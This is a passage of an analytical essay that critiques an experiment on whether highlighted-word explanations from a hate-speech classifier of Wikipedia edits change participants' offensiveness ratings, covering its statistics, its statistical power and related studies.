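The appeal process is untested, but Freitas dos Santos ran an experiment on whether the explanations influence readers. Participants judged sentences from Wikipedia edits before and after seeing which words had affected the model's output. On average, their judgements did not change significantly.

### The experiment

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers paid £13 an hour, £4 more than Prolific recommends, because the sentences were offensive. They replaced six of the original recruits, who had failed attention checks. They limited the study to people who identified as male or female and as black or white. Earlier research had suggested that women report misogyny more often than men and that black and white people perceive racism differently,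 so the researchers wanted to account for gender and race.

They randomly assigned participants to three groups of 38, each with the same mix of gender and ethnicity. One group saw the sentence with its words highlighted in green and red. Another saw a list of the words with the highest total scores across the training data, and the third saw both. The scores came from CAL.

Everyone judged the same 20 sentences, ten from the Misogyny class and ten from the Racism class, in random order. They rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with classifying each sentence as misogynistic or racist, first without an explanation and then immediately again with one. Each person gave 40 ratings, for a total of 4,560, or 2,280 pairs. The first question already named the class, so the explanation added only the word scores.

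### The estimates

The researchers analysed the ratings with a generalized additive model, which treats each rating as the sum of several influences:

rating = baseline + explanation + gender + ethnicity + participant + sentence

The participant term accounts for people who rate everything severely, and the sentence term accounts for sentences that almost everyone finds offensive. The explanation term is then the average shift from the first rating to the second. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

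| Explanation layout | Estimated shift | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | −0.22 | 0.63 | 0.72 | −1.46 to 1.02 |
| Word list | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 | −1.19 to 1.16 |
| Both | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.98 | −1.32 to 1.28 |

None of the three layouts had a significant effect on the ratings, and no layout differed significantly from another. Compared with the group that saw both highlighted words and the list, the estimate was −0.26 for highlighted words alone (p = 0.43) and −0.02 for the list alone (p = 0.95). The ratings depended heavily on the rater and the sentence.

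These estimates are probably not in points on the seven-point scale. The thesis treats the answers as ordinal, so the gap between a 5 and a 6 need not equal the gap between a 4 and a 5. The output looks like that of the R statistics package mgcv. According to R Documentation's *GAM ordered categorical family*, it handles such answers by estimating a hidden continuous variable and the cut-points that divide it into ratings. If the researchers used this option, a shift of −0.22 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by e^−0.22, or about 0.80. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing 6 or 7 before seeing the highlighting would have about a 44% chance afterwards.

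Gender and ethnicity had no significant effect either, although men gave lower ratings than women in every analysis. The gender difference was fairly close to significance when the researchers analysed all three groups together (p = 0.08). The model has a single gender term for all 20 sentences, so if men and women disagreed only about misogyny, the ten sentences about race would dilute the difference.

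Freitas dos Santos and colleagues give two possible reasons why the explanations had no influence. People may see hate speech online often enough to have a settled view of it before they read any explanation, or the model may already agree with them, so the scores give them no reason to reconsider. One participant's comment supports both reasons. The participant wrote that the scores "rather confirmed my thoughts", though they found a few sentences more harmless than the model did. Another wrote that the language was "very obvious for me in choosing an answer".

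The researchers could have separated the two reasons by including sentences with deliberately misleading scores. Participants who simply agreed with the model should change their ratings when its scores look wrong, while those with settled views should ignore the model even then.

### Effects the study could have missed

The confidence intervals are too wide to show that explanations have little influence. For a person who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing 6 or 7, the interval for highlighted words runs from 19% to 73%. The analysis cannot rule out a shift that large in either direction, which would matter a great deal to a community.

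This imprecision is surprising because the same people rated the same sentences twice, so differences between people and between sentences should cancel out. Yet the analysis estimated the effect of the highlighting less precisely than the difference between men and women in the same group. That difference has a standard error of 0.48, even though it compares different people.

The degrees of freedom in the results suggest an explanation. For the sentence term, they indicate roughly how many separate adjustments the model can make for individual sentences. The reference figure is 19 in the comparison between layouts, which fits 20 sentences, but 38 in all three comparisons with the unexplained ratings, which would fit 40. The analysis therefore seems to have treated the plain and explained versions of each sentence as two unrelated sentences.

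The reference figure is weak evidence on its own. Wood, who wrote the mgcv package, calls it "not very interpretable" in *ref.df in mgcv gam* (2019), a reply to a user's question. But the results also give the effective degrees of freedom, which estimate how many adjustments the model used. These are close to 37 in all three comparisons, while a model with one adjustment per sentence could use at most 20.

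If the analysis did separate the versions, it compared 20 plain sentences with 20 supposedly different ones. Any variation in how offensive the sentences are would then add to the uncertainty about the explanation. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On the hidden scale, individual answers have a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, once the model has allowed for the participant and the sentence. Each group gave 760 ratings without an explanation and 760 with one, so the standard error of the difference would be around

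√(3.29/760 + 3.29/760) ≈ 0.09

The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because seven categories carry less information than a continuous scale and people may react differently to the same explanation. It would still be far below 0.63. If the estimate for highlighted words stayed at −0.22, it would be about twice its standard error and close to the usual threshold for significance. This would mean the highlighting made people slightly less willing to call the sentences hate speech. For the other two layouts, the same correction would turn an inconclusive null result into fairly good evidence that the average effect is small.

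All of this is an inference from the printed results. The researchers published their data and code, so anyone could check it by rerunning the analysis with matched sentences.

The comparison between layouts is also limited by the size of the groups. The researchers chose 38 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.84, where Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They took this value, which is conventionally considered large, from an earlier experiment on visual explanations and trust in machine learning. In a simple comparison of two groups of 38, the chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) is just under 60%, and the chance of detecting a small one (d = 0.2) is about 14%. The study could easily have missed a small or medium difference in how persuasive the layouts were.

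An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If the highlighting convinced people that one sentence was misogynistic and that another was harmless, the two changes would cancel out in the average. A count of how many of the 2,280 second ratings differed from the first would reveal such changes, but the paper reports only the averages. The order of the questions may also have reduced the changes, since people who have just rated a sentence 6 may want to appear consistent when they see it again.

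### Sentences without a wrong flag

All 20 sentences came from edits that Freitas dos Santos had labelled as misogynistic or racist, so every classification that participants judged was correct by the study's own labels. A useful explanation should make people more confident in a correct flag and less confident in a wrong one. The study could measure only the first effect, which makes it a poor test of whether explanations help people to dispute a flag.

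The study had limited room to measure changes in participants' ratings. Seven of the ten sentences about race contain the N-word, and a participant who first rates such a sentence 7 cannot go any higher. Other sentences are hard to judge without context, which word scores don't provide. "Who was also employed previously as a prostitute" could be vandalism or an accurate line from a biography, depending on the article it came from. Participants saw neither the article nor the rest of the edit.

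It is also unclear whether explanations should change people's views of a norm. If the system's explanations pulled members towards the model's view, their labels would partly repeat what the model had already learned and be less useful for correcting it. For this purpose, the best explanation might show people exactly what the model did and leave their opinion of the sentence unchanged. The ratings don't show whether this happened or whether people ignored or misread the explanation, because nobody asked participants why they thought the model had reached its decision.

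### Comments as evidence of corrective feedback

Despite the null result, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful because they prompt people to give corrective feedback when they disagree with the model, and because they reveal faults that measures such as recall miss. The evidence comes from an optional comment box at the end of the questionnaire. Most of the 114 comments were irrelevant to the study's question. The researchers discuss 13, of which four concern familiarity with hate speech, five the questionnaire's design and four the model's accuracy.

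One of the four comments on accuracy described the highlighting as "strangely unfocused in some instances". Another participant complained that the model was "unaware of racial nuances behind certain phrases", citing "big lipped", which it had not highlighted. The researchers suggest that the model may have missed such terms because they were so rare in the training data, perhaps appearing only once.

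The comment about "big lipped" is good evidence for the second advantage. The participant noticed a gap in what the model had learned, even though the model could still classify the sentence correctly because it also contained a slur. A table of recalls would not have shown this gap, which an engineer could respond to by collecting more examples.

It is much weaker evidence for the first. Participants had no way to correct the model, so the study could not show whether they would have. No group commented without seeing explanations, so it is unclear how many objections the explanations prompted. The existing system also could not have used this comment, which was an objection to the model's reasons and not to the label.

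The participants also differed from the members who would most need an explanation. They were paid a fixed fee to judge strangers' sentences, whereas someone whose edit was blocked knows what they meant and wants the edit published. That person may read the explanation more carefully, or may dismiss it because they resent the decision it supports.

### What other experiments measured

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues compare their result with several earlier experiments, and the findings seem to disagree partly because each experiment measured something different. Arora and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understood a model that separates real hotel reviews from fake ones. Explanations of single reviews did not help participants predict the model's decisions on new ones. But participants who saw general patterns, taken from a simpler model that imitated the original, could edit a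 review to lower the model's confidence. A member revising a blocked edit faces a similar task, so the word list might help them even though it did not change anyone's opinion in the Wikipedia study.

Radensky and colleagues (2022) found that people better understood how a recommender system could improve when they saw local and global explanations together than when they saw either kind alone. In the Wikipedia study, showing both layouts made no significant difference. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may learn a good deal about a model's faults without changing their minds about whether a sentence is racist. Radensky and colleagues' question is more relevant to the claim about corrective feedback.

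Schuff and colleagues (2022) studied an earlier step, how people interpret highlighting. They asked participants how important a word was to the model's output and examined whether irrelevant properties, such as the word's length or position, affected their answers. Asking a similar question in the Wikipedia study would have shown whether participants understood the green and red shading.

None of these experiments involved people whose own posts had been blocked. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert came closer in 2019 with a study of a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. The data were observational, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of communities or moderators that give explanations. Many of the explanations also told users about the community's norms, which a list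 of word scores does not do.

Later work on hate speech has looked at moderators, whose task is closer to that of members reviewing an appeal. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that structured explanations made social media moderators faster. The Wikipedia study's ratings would not show a change in speed, but it could matter to a small community with many appeals to review. *Hate Explained* (2025) tested seven moderation settings with 100 people. The settings included tags for a text's intent and the group it concerns, which come closer than highlighted words to explaining why a norm forbids the text.

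Freitas dos Santos and colleagues want to repeat their study with norms that people know less well, such as how many messages to send during an online meeting. They expect participants to start with weaker opinions and so adapt more readily to the system's explanations. That seems likely, but in an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), which they also discuss, explanations did not help participants who knew little about the subject of a decision to understand the model, recognise its uncertainty or trust it to the right degree. Newcomers to a community might therefore follow an explanation more often and be worse at noticing when it is wrong.
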